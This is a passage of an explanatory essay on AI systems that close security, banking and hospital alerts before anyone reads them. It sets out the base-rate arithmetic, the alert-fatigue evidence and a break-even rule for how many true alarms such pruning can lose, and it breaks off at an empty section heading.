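# Cutting false alarms in AI alert triage and the true alarms lost with them

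## Alerts, triage and the arithmetic of rare events

An alert is an automatic notice that something may need a person's attention. Security software raises one when a computer behaves as though an intruder controlled it, a bank's monitoring system raises one when money moves through an account in an odd pattern, and a bedside monitor raises one when a patient's heart rate leaves its set range. Hospitals usually say "alarm", and the two words are interchangeable. Triage is deciding which alerts a person looks at, in what order, and which to close unread.

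In all three settings, staff receive more alerts than they can read, and most of the alerts are false or call for no action. Organisations have long reduced the number with rules or limits, or simply by ignoring some alerts. Increasingly, an AI model does this by closing alerts before anyone has seen them. Most of those closures are correct, but some dismiss a real break-in or cardiac arrest, and the percentages usually reported for such systems give a very poor idea of how many. This is mostly because the events worth catching are rare, which makes several familiar measures of quality nearly useless.

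### From detector to response

An alert passes through up to four steps. A detector raises it, and a pruning stage then closes it or passes it on. The pruning stage may be a fixed rule, a score threshold, a daily cap or an AI model. A reviewer examines whatever gets through, and the review may lead to a response. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security literature, also separates generating alerts from screening them afterwards. The distinction matters because a pruning stage can lose true alarms but cannot recover an event that the detector never flagged.

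A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstructed one break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In November 2021 an attacker entered a server through a database account that had no password. The centre's monitoring tool raised its first alert at 3:44 a.m., because the server had scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds. An automatic blocker, which handles alerts that match high-confidence attack patterns, stopped the attacker's probes of other internal machines. The compromised server stayed online until an analyst recognised the incident and disconnected the machine at 7:11.

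At a bank, an account might receive nine cash deposits in two weeks, each slightly under $10,000, the amount above which US banks must report cash transactions. The monitoring system raises an alert because splitting up cash to stay below that threshold is a known laundering technique. A model in the pruning stage may give the alert a low score and close it because the customer runs a restaurant and restaurants take cash. If the model passes the alert on, an investigator reviews the account history and may file a suspicious activity report, which US banks must send to the government when they suspect a crime.

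The hospital case comes from *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* (Clifford, Long and colleagues, 2008). A heart monitor in an intensive care unit raises an alarm for asystole (a stopped heart). Before the alarm reaches a nurse, an algorithm checks about the last 20 seconds of a separate signal, the blood pressure measured inside an artery. If the pressure wave shows a normal pulse, the heart is evidently beating and the fault is probably in the electrodes, so the algorithm suppresses the alarm. Otherwise the alarm sounds and the nurse goes to the bed.

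Security teams also distinguish an alert from an incident. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, define an alert as one potential threat found by a detector and an incident as a group of related alerts. The Illinois break-in was one incident and 1,101 alerts, a difference that will matter when counting losses.

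### Three meanings of "false positive"

People who complain about false positives may mean any of three things. The narrowest is a false alarm, where the reported event didn't happen. For example, an electric scalpel can disturb the heart trace and set off an alarm for an abnormal rhythm that the patient doesn't have.

The second is the benign trigger, where the detector correctly identifies activity that turns out to be legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that most of what the practitioners called false positives were benign triggers. One example is an alert about an outdated, vulnerable version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps because other software depends on it. Something similar happens in hospitals when a nurse draws blood from an arterial line, which disrupts the pressure reading,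 and the monitor correctly reports that the reading is abnormal.

A non-actionable alert is also technically correct, but nobody needs to act on it. The international standard for medical alarms, as *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) summarises it, treats an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. An alarm for a brief dip in blood oxygen that corrects itself is non-actionable by this definition, and *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) uses it as a standard example.

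Some products build part of this into their forms. Microsoft requires analysts who close an incident in Sentinel, its alert-management product, to choose a label. The labels separate "benign positive" (suspicious but expected) from two kinds of false positive, one for faulty alert logic and one for faulty data. Many published figures still combine these categories.

The distinction affects which alerts a pruning stage can safely close. A loose electrode is an equipment fault, but a benign trigger is benign because of something outside the alert, such as a security test scheduled for this week or the fact that an account belongs to the backup software. An identical alert next month may be an attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule that fires when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer, including those of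 its antivirus program. Upgrades of that program kept setting off the rule, so the maintainer added an exception for machine accounts, which computers use for their own housekeeping. The fix was sensible, but the rule no longer fires when an intruder works through a machine account. WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* describes a product that goes further and automatically closes a detection if it matches an earlier false positive.

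Failed attacks fit none of the three meanings well. Alahmadi and colleagues note that earlier researchers labelled them "irrelevant positives", but object that a failed attack is still malicious activity, unlike a legacy Java installation. The choice of whether to count failed attacks as true alarms can change the share of true alarms by a factor of thousands.

### Two measured breakdowns

Yang and colleagues show how large the factor is, using 115.6 million network alerts from the Illinois centre, whose security team has nine members. The alerts averaged about 134,000 a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 24,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022, after the centre had installed its automatic blocker. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause. True attacks, meaning those that compromised a system or did damage, accounted for 0.01%,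 failed attempts for 27%, and benign triggers for 49%. They could not explain the remaining 24%.

So the share of true alarms is 0.01% if only successful attacks count and more than 27% if attempts count too. Both definitions are defensible, but an analyst who can do nothing useful about repeated failed password guesses will prefer the first.

Among the benign triggers, outside security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million alerts, and logging failures caused another 2.6 million. The researchers counted an alert as a benign trigger only when they had clear evidence, so 49% is a minimum. The unexplained quarter may include more benign triggers, ordinary false alarms, failed attacks or, as the researchers acknowledge, true attacks that the team missed. The blocker handled 45% of the alerts, which still left the analysts nearly 14,000 a day.

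The 0.01% represents 1,114 alerts, of which 1,101 came from the November 2021 break-in. Two other attacks produced 12 alerts and one alert. A pruning stage could have closed a thousand of these alerts and still left analysts enough to find every attack, or it could have closed only one and lost an attack completely. A system can therefore look good when losses are counted in alerts and bad when they are counted in incidents, or the reverse.

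In the same data, four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, so pruning did not cause those misses. Account holders reported two of the four, and other people or tools caught the other two.

The data come from one SOC with an unusually open research network and leave out alerts from individual computers, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. Still, this is a rare case of a SOC letting researchers use its own records of successful attacks to classify its alerts.

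The classic hospital count comes from Tsien and Fackler's *Poor prognosis for existing monitors in the intensive care unit* (1997). A trained observer watched one bed at a time in a children's intensive care unit for 298 hours over ten weeks and recorded 2,942 alarms, about ten an hour for one bed. The observer judged each alarm, and the bedside nurse confirmed the judgement. Of the alarms, 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and significant.

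They also noted whether each alarm was linked to someone doing something to the patient. Only 2% of the alarms with a clear link were significant, against 11% of those clearly without one. Automatically silencing all the linked alarms would have removed 18% of the total, or roughly 530 alarms, including about 11 of the 235 or so significant ones.

Monitors have changed since 1997, and so has the share of alarms that are false, at least in some units. Clifford and colleagues cite a later study, in a paediatric unit with newer equipment, that collected 196 hours of data and judged 89% of alarms clinically relevant and only 5% false. One small dataset doesn't overturn the older finding, but the 86% figure for false alarms came from one generation of monitors on one ward and shouldn't be applied to intensive care in general.

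### Why a very accurate detector still produces mostly false alarms

The Illinois figures don't necessarily mean that the detector is poor. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explained why, and the reason has been familiar in computer security since. The base rate is the share of all cases that are true. People tend to ignore it when they judge what a positive result means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

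Axelsson begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, so only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive are sick.

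Intrusion detection has the same structure with a worse ratio. Axelsson supposes a small installation whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are intrusive and the base rate is 0.00002. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

$P(I|A) = \dfrac{P(I) \cdot P(A|I)}{P(I) \cdot P(A|I) + P(\neg I) \cdot P(A|\neg I)}$

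Here P(A|I) is the detection rate, the share of intrusions that set off an alarm, and P(A|¬I) is the false alarm rate, the share of innocent events that do. The false alarm rate dominates because it is multiplied by 0.99998 in the second term of the denominator, while the detection rate is multiplied by only 0.00002 wherever it appears.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and flags one innocent event in a thousand. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the detector raises about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones. Only about 2% of its alarms are true. For two in three alarms to be true, the false alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000. At that rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of true alarms from 66% to 58%.

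Axelsson chose these inputs himself and says that the probabilities are subjective. His model also treats every intrusion as the same kind of event. His view of how many false alarms people tolerate comes from research on workplaces such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments on security staff. These limits do little to weaken his main argument, which needs only that harmless events vastly outnumber intrusions, and Yang and colleagues' measurements support that. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, Axelsson's installation would see about 1,000 false alarms a day for its two intrusions. Axelsson claimed only that nobody had yet shown better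 performance in realistic conditions, not that it was impossible.

### What pruning does to ten true alarms in ten thousand

The pruning stage works on the alerts the detector raises. Suppose that 10,000 alerts arrive in a day and 10 of them are true, a base rate of 0.1%. That is more than ten times the share of successful-attack alerts in Illinois, so the example is generous. The other 9,990 are benign in one of the three senses. Suppose also that the pruning stage closes 90% of the benign alerts and 30% of the true ones. These round numbers are invented and don't describe any actual product.

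| | Closed | Passed to reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Benign | 8,991 | 999 | 9,990 |
| Total | 8,994 | 1,006 | 10,000 |

The loss rate is the share of true alarms reaching the stage that are closed there (3 of 10, or 30%). Security papers usually call this the "false-negative rate", and Clifford and colleagues call it the "true alarm suppression rate". Precision is the share of passed alerts that are true (7 of 1,006, or 0.7%, up from 0.1% before pruning). Negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that were benign (8,991 of 8,994, or 99.97%).

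The stage has lost almost a third of the true alarms, yet the last figure is close to 100%. If it had closed all 10 true alarms along with the same 8,991 benign ones, its negative predictive value would be 99.89%. If it had closed none of the true alarms, the value would be 100%, so the best and worst cases differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Axelsson noticed the same effect in detectors and described it as the base-rate fallacy in reverse: where intrusions are this rare, "no alarm" is nearly always the right answer, whatever the detection rate. The size of the effect depends on the base rate. With 8% of alarms significant, as on Tsien and Fackler's ward, a stage with the same two closing rates would have a negative predictive value of 97.2%, and would look worse than the SOC stage despite losing the same share of true alarms.

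Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less help, because a system that catches nothing can score higher than the stage in the table. A system that closes every alert makes 9,990 correct decisions in 10,000, for an accuracy of 99.9%. The stage in the table makes 8,998, or 90%.

Pruning can still help in this example. Suppose the reviewers have time for about 1,000 alerts a day. If they picked at random from the unpruned queue, they would open one of the 10 true alarms on an average day, compared with about seven after pruning. But if they could have read all 10,000 alerts carefully, pruning would lose three true alarms a day and save only time. The fair comparison depends on how many alerts people would have handled without pruning, and how well they respond when most of the queue is noise.

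A team can set a limit on the loss rate. Ndichu and colleagues define the filter's task as closing at least a target share of alerts while losing as few malicious ones as possible, because a missed threat can do far more harm than an unnecessary check. They put the usual tolerance in production systems at a loss rate below 2%. In the example, a 2% loss rate would mean losing one true alarm every five days, compared with the fifteen that the stage above loses in the same period.

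### Threshold and discrimination

A pruning stage can be made to produce fewer false alarms in two quite different ways. Most such stages, including AI models, score each alert for how likely it is to be true and pass on those above a threshold. The scores of benign alerts cluster towards the low end, and those of true alarms cluster higher up. The two clusters nearly always overlap, so wherever the threshold is set, some benign alerts score above it and some true alarms score below.

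OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for anaesthetists, explains bedside alarms with the same picture, which comes from signal detection theory. The threshold is the decision criterion, β. The discriminability index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), or discrimination, is the distance between the humps relative to their width. Anyone with access to the settings can move the threshold in a minute, but no setting will change the discrimination, which depends on what the system measures and how well it measures it.

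If both humps are bell curves of equal width, the stage in the example has a d′ of about 1.8. If we keep d′ fixed and move only the threshold, we get the following results, again for 10 true alarms among 10,000 alerts.

| Benign alerts passed | True alarms lost, of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 6,979 | 0.1 | 0.14% |
| 2,997 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 999 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 4.4 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 7 | 2.9% |

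Each step down the table leaves a shorter queue with a larger share of true alarms, but loses more true alarms overall. At this level of discrimination, keeping losses to 2% would mean passing about 6,000 benign alerts a day, which is hardly pruning at all. Real scores seldom follow bell curves, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, but stricter filtering loses more true alarms whatever the shape of the distribution.

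Detectors that use fixed rules instead of scores involve much the same trade-off. A rule that describes an attack in general terms catches more variations of it but also flags more innocent activity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in SOCs, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increased analysts' workload.

Better discrimination moves the score distributions of benign and true alerts further apart, so both kinds of error can fall. If d′ rises from 1.8 to 3, the stage can pass 500 benign alerts instead of 1,000 and lose about one true alarm instead of three. In practice, the improvement usually has to come from information that the original detector lacked. Clifford and colleagues, for example, checked heart alarms against arterial blood pressure, which a loose chest electrode doesn't affect. The check removed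 60% of the false alarms across five types of life-threatening heart alarm. It suppressed true alarms in only one type, ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that doesn't always disturb the pressure wave.

A claim that a product closes 90% of benign alerts doesn't show how many true alarms it also closes. If the product's discrimination (d′) is 3, it closes fewer than one true alarm in 10. If d′ is 1.8, it closes three in 10. The claim would also be true of a product with no discrimination that closes 90% of all alerts at random, including nine in 10 true alarms.

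## Alert fatigue and whether fewer alerts mean fewer misses

The best argument for letting software close alerts, even if some are true alarms, is that people already miss many true alarms. A true alarm is missed whether a filter closes it or nobody opens it. Even with an automatic blocker running, the Illinois centre's nine-person security team faced nearly 14,000 alerts a day. If all nine had spent an eight-hour day only on alerts, they would have had about 18 seconds for each.

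Fewer alerts can do more than save time. People who have seen hundreds of false alarms may respond slowly to the next one or dismiss it, which researchers call alert fatigue. If fatigue is strong, people handle every alert in a shorter queue better, so a filter that loses some true alarms can still increase the number of true alarms people act on. How far this holds depends on why people miss true alarms.

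### Lack of time, distrust and rarity

Sometimes reviewers run out of time and reach an alert late or never. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Any reduction in the number of alerts helps with this problem, whatever reviewers think of the system that generates them.

A reviewer who distrusts alerts sees one in time but ignores it, having learned that alerts like it are nearly always false. This is the "cry wolf" effect. One proposed mechanism is probability matching, in which people learn to respond to a signal about as often as it has turned out to matter. If that is right, the response rate depends on the share of alerts that are true, not on the number of alerts. A daily cap that drops alerts at random would then give reviewers more time for each alert but no more reason to believe it.

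Even reviewers who have time and trust the detector can miss true alarms because true alarms are rare. In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Pruning should help by making true alarms less rare, but perhaps not by much. The hypothetical pruning stage in the previous section raised the share of true alerts from 0.1% to 0.7%, so its reviewers would still see more than 140 benign alerts for each true one. Investigating a security alert is also quite different from scanning an image, so the laboratory results don't show how large the effect would be in a SOC.

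### Nurses on camera

Some of the most direct evidence on fatigue comes from *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015). The researchers filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a patient's room. When an alarm of a potentially life-threatening type sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared those times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

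| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until nurses had answered 50% / 75% of alarms | Ward: minutes until nurses had answered 50% / 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 / 8.0 | 9.8 / 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 / 17.8 | 11.6 / 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 / 28.4 | 8.3 / 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median wait was ten times as long for the patients with the most alarms as for those with the fewest. On the ward, the median hardly varied and was shortest for the patients with the most alarms, but a quarter of their alarms waited almost an hour. The median doesn't show these long waits, which are the ones that matter if one of those alarms is real.

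The equipment may be part of the explanation. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", not what was wrong. A nurse down the corridor could judge the alarm only from past experience with that patient.

One weakness of the comparison, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the patient was. A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours is unusual, and the nurse may be slow because of other work or because they had found a loose sensor in that room five minutes earlier. Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue may explain the pattern. Only 13% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care and 1% of those on the ward were actionable, so most of the slow responses probably did no harm. The researchers saw too few real emergencies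 to study the response to them separately.

Actionable alarms are also rare in larger video samples. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, reports on a later project with 551 hours of recorded care, in which only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

Other hospital evidence is limited. Paine, Goel and colleagues searched 35 years of literature for *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) and found only two studies that related nurses' alarm load to their response time. One was the video study. In the other, on an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. That study found no link between response time and exposure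 to false alarms in particular, which is some evidence against the cry-wolf explanation and fits a shortage of time somewhat better.

### Doctors and repeated reminders

Researchers can study many more alerts when the alerts are pop-ups in patients' electronic records. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. These alerts went to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York clinics between 2010 and 2013.

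Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of acceptance, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder about the same patient within a year) was associated with a 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians also didn't gradually stop responding to new reminders. Of six that the clinics introduced during the study, only a flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a decline, and it naturally becomes less relevant as the season goes on. But Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

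The 30% figure is large enough that removing reminders at random could slightly increase the number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets four reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, close to the median in this study. That makes 0.8 accepted reminders per visit. If one of the four is removed at random and the 30% relationship is causal, the clinician accepts 28.6% of the remaining three, or 0.86 per visit. For a clinician who starts with three reminders per visit, the same calculation gives a small loss.

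The association may not be causal, because the study compares clinicians with one another, and those who get four reminders per visit may differ in other ways from those who get three. Ancker and colleagues also had no way to check which overrides were mistakes, and many overrides of such alerts are correct. They cite a smaller study in which experts reviewed charts to identify inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor the experts could link to these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that had arrived at the same time. This finding bears more directly on the case for pruning alerts, because it concerns alerts that deserved a response.

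When a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, its override rate can fall even if staff pay no more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues also cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. If the pharmacists had acted on 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode, they would act on the same 7 out of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86%.

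### Compliance, reliance and air traffic control

Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance if people find out about them.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a laboratory study of student pilots. The students did a tracking task that stood in for flying while using an alerting display to watch for nearby aircraft. As the display produced more false alerts, they complied less often but did better at the tracking task, which suggests that ignoring a poor alarm can be a sensible use of attention.

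Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts given to working controllers at five US air traffic facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft were about to come too close. Overall, 47% were false, and the rate varied between facilities. Controllers at facilities with higher false-alert rates didn't ignore more of the true alerts or answer them later, which suggests they hadn't learned to distrust the alerts. Their aircraft didn't lose separation more often either. In many cases the controller had already acted before the alert sounded.

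That last detail probably explains the result. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar constantly, so the alert is a backup to their own judgement. A nurse at the other end of a ward can't see the patient, and a security analyst can see 10,000 computers only through the tools that raise the alerts. A false alert rate of 47% is also low compared with rates in security and medicine, though other estimates for air traffic control are higher. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) put nuisance alerts at 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at centres that handle aircraft en route. So the controllers' good record shows that cry-wolf effects aren't inevitable, but it is weak evidence about people who depend on the alarm to know that anything has happened.

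Reliance gets less attention in arguments about pruning, but it can lead to more misses. A pruning stage removes many false alarms and some true ones. If reviewers come to trust the absence of an alert, they may stop making the independent checks that used to catch events without an alarm. A controller who waited for the alert would lose the head start that Wickens and colleagues observed. Since reviewers seldom learn that an alert was wrongly closed, their trust in a quiet queue can keep growing when it shouldn't.

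### What security analysts report

In security, most evidence on alert fatigue comes from analysts' own accounts. Ndichu and colleagues describe the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues as evidence of "analyst perceptions" that decisions get worse under a steady stream of false positives. These accounts are useful because analysts know things about their work that logs don't record. Analysts describe coping by skimming alerts by severity and suppressing whole categories. But how tired analysts feel may not match how many attacks they miss.

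In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, a doctor says of the hospital's records system, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey of alert fatigue would count this answer as a success, even though the doctor doesn't rely on the alerts.

Recent hospital reviews cite similar evidence. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British nurses in which those with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those with fewer than 10. The vigilance figures are self-reported, and the study measured nurses at only one point in time. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerting found mainly negative effects,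 including staff switching alarms off, while 14 found positive effects.

Ndichu and colleagues cite industry reports of growing backlogs of uninvestigated security alerts. The size of a backlog depends heavily on what an organisation counts as an alert and as an investigation, so a single percentage for the whole industry wouldn't mean much. Records from one company can be more informative, and a British regulator has published some.

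### Target and Capita

The 2013 data breach at Target, a US retailer, is the standard example of alert fatigue. Late that year, attackers stole details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), FireEye, a malware detection product, raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed software to move the stolen data out, and again when they updated it around 2 and 3 December. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The alerts were correct, but the security team didn't react, and it had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. Data began to leave the network on 2 December. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

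There is little evidence that fatigue was to blame. The committee's staff worked from press reports and published analyses, before Target had finished its own investigation. They note that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary" and that it is "possible" Target's staff took it for a false positive if the system raised alerts often. They don't say how often it did. The case shows that a correct alert can go unanswered for days, but the committee's staff did not establish why this one was.

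The breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company that administers pensions among other things, is much better documented. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the response. At 7:52 a.m. on 22 March 2023, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. At 8:00, Capita's security software raised an alert of the second-highest priority, which Capita aimed to respond to within an hour. At about 8:50, the SOC received another alert that it had missed this target. At 12:21 the attackers were using an administrator account that gave them wide access to the network. The SOC isolated the computer at 6:07 p.m. on 24 March, 58 hours after the first alert, but by then the attackers no longer needed it. They copied almost a terabyte of data, including the records of 6.7 million people, and then deployed ransomware.

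Capita objected that its software had stopped the malicious process at once. The ICO replied that the process had run long enough to download two more attack tools, and that someone still had to disconnect the computer from the network. The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have contained the attack. Capita accepted the findings and agreed to pay a £14 million penalty, which also covered separate weaknesses in its network.

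Capita also argued that its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than usual. Daily alerts in March were 22% above average, and alerts of this priority had doubled. But the SOC had been missing its targets for months. It aimed to answer 95% of these alerts within an hour and answered 25% in March. In December and January, when there were considerably fewer alerts, it answered 23% and 19%.

So fewer alerts did not mean faster responses at Capita, at least within that range. The likely reason is that Capita often had only one analyst on each shift, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. That analyst may have been overloaded even in the quiet months, so a modest cut in alerts would have changed little. Nothing in the notice suggests that the analyst saw the alert and disbelieved it. The delay seems to have come from a lack of time, made worse by slow manual procedures.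 A deep cut in alerts, more staff or automatic isolation of infected computers could each have helped.

### The break-even loss rate

The argument for pruning depends on one comparison. Suppose T true alarms reach the pruning stage. Let h₀ be the share that reviewers act on in time without pruning, h₁ the share they act on in time among the true alarms that pruning lets through, and m the loss rate.

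Without pruning, reviewers act on h₀T true alarms. With pruning, (1 − m)T get through and reviewers act on h₁(1 − m)T. Pruning therefore increases the number acted on only if h₁(1 − m) is greater than h₀, which rearranges to:

$m < 1 - \dfrac{h_0}{h_1}$

If an overloaded team acts on half of its true alarms and pruning would raise this to 80% of those that remain, then h₀/h₁ is 0.625, and the team can lose up to 37.5% of true alarms without acting on fewer than before. At that loss rate, 62.5 of every 100 true alarms would remain, and the team would act on 80% of them, or 50, the same number as before. A team that would improve from 85% to 90% can tolerate a loss rate of only 5.6%.

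The example stage in the previous section lost 30% of true alarms. It would still raise the number of true alarms the overloaded team acts on from 50 in 100 to 56, but it would cut the better team's number from 85 to 63. The product's own test results would not show which team it would help and which it would harm, since the product and its settings are the same for both.

Since h₁ can't exceed 1, the tolerable loss can't exceed 1 − h₀. If a team acts on 95% of its true alarms, a filter that loses more than 5% of them can't help it catch more, even if pruning made the reviewers perfect. The team might still prune to save money, but it should then say that it is giving up true alarms to reduce labour.

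The condition is simpler when lack of time is the only problem. Suppose reviewers open alerts at random until the day ends, pruning shortens the queue enough for them to open everything that remains, and they judge each alert as well as before. Then h₀/h₁ is the share of alerts they used to open, and the break-even loss rate is the share they used to leave unopened. A team that leaves 40% of its queue unopened could accept a filter that loses up to 40% of true alarms.

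However, few teams choose alerts at random. Most start with those marked most severe, and if the severity ratings are reasonably accurate, the unopened 40% holds well under 40% of the true alarms. If it holds only 10% of them, the tolerable loss from a new filter drops to 10%. A fair test would compare the new filter with the team's existing way of choosing which alerts to read, since that is also a filter.

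Capita's figures show that a poor current response rate is not enough to justify pruning, because the result also depends heavily on h₁. Suppose the SOC handled true alerts no faster than other alerts, so that h₀ for a response within an hour was about 0.25. If pruning had raised the response rate to the SOC's 95% target, it would have been worthwhile at any loss rate below 74%. If the response rate had stayed the same, as it did in the quieter months, losing any true alerts would have made things worse.

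Measuring h₁ after the filter is in place has the same problem as the pharmacists' override rate. Suppose reviewers act on 50 of 100 true alarms, and a filter closes 37 of the 50 they would have missed anyway. They still act on 50, now out of 63, so h₁ is 79%. The formula correctly shows no gain or loss, but someone who saw the response rate rise from 50% to 79% might wrongly conclude that the filter had reduced alert fatigue.

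One intrusion can raise a thousand alerts, so a SOC should apply the formula to incidents rather than alerts, and count an incident as lost only if the pruning stage closes every alert that would have revealed it in time. With a heart monitor, an emergency may produce only one alarm, so the number of true alarms lost can equal the number of emergencies missed.

### Studies that come near to measuring both sides

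Settling the matter for a given workplace would require measuring h₀, h₁ and m there, which none of the studies above does. The nearest is a randomised trial, described by Paine and colleagues, in a unit where patients recover from anaesthesia. The researchers lowered the alarm threshold for blood oxygen from 90% to 85%. There were 61% fewer alarms, but significantly more episodes in which patients' oxygen really was low.

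The outcome in this trial reflects both the alarms lost and any benefit to staff from having fewer alarms, and the net effect was bad. But this is only one trial of a crude change. Lowering a limit moves the threshold without changing how well the system separates true alarms from false ones, so the result is weak evidence about a filter that uses better information. We also can't tell from the trial whether staff answered the remaining alarms any faster.

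Other hospital projects in the same review had better results, but they are harder to interpret. One combined wider alarm limits and short delays with continuous monitoring of all high-risk patients, and reported fewer emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care. The extra monitoring may well explain the improvement. Another reported fewer alarms and no missed cases of sudden deterioration, but it gave no statistical test of the reduction, and such cases are rare enough that there could easily be none during a short project.

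Teams can also raise the response rate without closing any alerts. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, the share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after the unit introduced a manual on handling alarms, which removed none of them. An effective response meant that a nurse checked and interpreted the alarm, then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. If a filter had produced the same improvement for true alarms, it could have removed up to 17% of them without reducing the number that received an effective response. The study was a before-and-after comparison that covered all alarms, true and false, so the 17% is only a rough guide, but the result does suggest that teams can improve on an untouched queue without pruning it.

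Security research offers even less on this point. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a small number had tested a system in production. They recommend that researchers studying filters report how much the queue shrinks at a fixed loss rate. That would improve on current practice, but it would still leave h₀ and h₁ unknown.

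## Where the pressure to cut false alarms comes from

Few teams have the figures needed to calculate a break-even loss rate, so the number of alerts a pruning stage closes depends mostly on what people notice, pay for and get blamed for.

These incentives arguably lead teams to close too many alerts. People see false alarms every day but learn about missed attacks rarely and late, so buyers and managers judge products and teams mostly on false alarms. The easiest way for teams to do well on that measure is to close more alerts, and they have little incentive to leave them open. Each step of this argument is at least partly true of security operations, but the last fails in parts of banking and medicine, where teams can even face pressure to close fewer.

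### Daily noise and late discoveries

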